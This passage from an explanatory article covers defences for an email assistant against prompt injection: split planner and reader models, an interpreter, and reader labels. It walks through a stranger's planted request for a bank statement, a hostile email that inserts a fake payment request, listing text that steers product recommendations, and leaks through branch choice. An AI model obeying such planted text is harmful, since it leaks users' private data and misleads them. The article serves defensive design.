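A safer version of the inbox assistant could combine these ideas. Its planning model sees only the user's requests. A second model reads mail but has no tools, and an interpreter runs the plan and tracks the labels. The mail software labels each message as readable by its sender and recipients, so it labels the bank statement as readable by the bank and the user.

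A single policy lets the assistant send any information from the mailbox only to people who are already allowed to read it. The interpreter treats a web request as a message to the public, so private data can't go into a web address. It also shows answers as plain text, without clickable links or images that load from outside.

The stranger's email again contains a planted request for the latest bank statement. When the user asks for the morning summary, the plan has only three steps: fetch the unread mail, have the second model summarise it, and show the summary. Even if the email completely deceives the second model, the plan has no step that searches for a statement or sends anything.

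The attack gets further if the user says, "Reply to this email with the information they want." Now the task really does require a search and an outgoing message:

1. The interpreter fetches the stranger's email. It is readable by the user and the stranger.
2. The second model reads the email to work out what the sender wants. It obeys the planted paragraph and returns "latest bank statement" as the search term.
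3. The interpreter searches the mailbox and finds the statement, which is readable by the user and the bank.
4. The second model drafts a reply that contains the statement's details. The draft depends on both the email and the statement, so only the user may read it: {user, stranger} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}.
5. The plan calls for the interpreter to send the draft to the stranger. The stranger isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter refuses.

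The rule about permitted readers stops this leak. Committing to a plan in advance would not have been enough, because the agent never departed from its plan. Encoding the statement, as in ShadowLeak, wouldn't help the attacker, because anything made from the statement keeps the statement's label. A forged record like those Choi and colleagues used would still carry the stranger's label, because the mail software attaches labels before any model reads the message.

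#### A legitimate request that the rule blocks

Suppose the user's accountant writes to ask for the latest bank statement, and the user again tells the assistant to reply with the requested information. The assistant makes the same plan and finds the same statement. The accountant isn't among the statement's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the reply again.

The interpreter cannot distinguish these two cases because the labels don't record that the user trusts the accountant and wants her to have the statement. The software could ask the user to approve the message, but the protection would then depend on the user paying attention.

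The user could instead add the accountant to the list of people who may read bank statements. The assistant would then handle her requests without interruption. But anyone who broke into her email account could ask for the statements and receive them.

The rebuilt assistant would also struggle with a request to "deal with my email". The right actions depend on what each message asks for, so the planning model can't choose them before the messages have been read. The developer could let the second model choose from a short list of permitted responses, such as scheduling a meeting or drafting a reply for the user to check. Any other action would have to wait for the user.

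### What an attacker can still do

#### Mislead the user

The second model can still write a false summary, for example one that lists the stranger's invoice as overdue. The reader rule doesn't block this summary because no data leaves the application, but the user may believe it and pay the invoice.

An attacker may be able to influence the user without lying. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested assistants that recommend products and services. A provider added text to its own listing telling any assistant to favour the product, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with the next step. The provider knew nothing about the user, but the assistant used its own private knowledge of the user to make the recommendation more persuasive. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the added text raised the share of users who chose the product by an average of 77.4,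 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments.

All the users in that study were language models, so the figures don't predict how people would behave. The researchers also chose products that met the user's basic requirements. Even so, an outsider can benefit from private data that never leaves the system.

#### Misuse the tools a task needs

He, Zhu and colleagues distinguish control-flow attacks, which need a tool that the user's task doesn't require, from data-flow attacks, which only change what the agent does with tools it already needs. Fixing the agent's plan in advance stops control-flow attacks. Data-flow attacks are harder to stop because the agent has a good reason to use the tool.

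The reader rule blocks data-flow attacks that send private information to the wrong person, but a message can be harmful without containing private information. If the user asks the assistant to summarise a project thread for a colleague, a hostile email in the thread could cause the assistant to include a request for the colleague to approve a payment. The colleague is allowed to read the thread, so the rule allows the summary to be sent from the user's own address.

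A stricter policy could forbid any outgoing message that contains untrusted text. That would stop the false payment request, but it would also prevent the assistant from forwarding summaries of outside mail. No defence can help much if the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that outsiders can edit. AttriGuard explicitly excludes this case because the user has given outsiders the authority to choose the agent's actions.

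#### Learn from permitted choices

Labeling the contents of requests doesn't stop leaks through the choice of which request to make, such as the leak in ZombieAgent. If a plan opens one public page when the user's bank balance is low and another when it is high, neither request contains the balance, but anyone who can see which page was opened learns whether the balance is low or high.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES stops only direct flows of data. They considered a stronger guarantee that would also cover data revealed through an agent's choices, but it would essentially prevent the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read private data. An inbox assistant, for example, could not send mail after opening the inbox. Peters-Gill and colleagues' system has a similar limit, because untrusted data can still determine which branch of an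 approved plan the agent follows. The planning model writes those branches without access to hostile text, so an attacker can't add a branch that would help them, but the planner might create one by accident.

#### Exploit a badly written policy

The interpreter enforces whatever policy it is given, including a bad one. If the developer trusts every address in the user's contacts, and the mail program automatically adds anyone who emails the user, a stranger can become a trusted recipient by sending an email. An allowlist has the same flaw if it includes a site where anyone can create an account. Labels can also be wrong, as when a shared folder labelled as the company's own work contains files that customers uploaded.

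The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain policies among the system's main limitations and says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface, which would leave most of the policy-writing to vendors.
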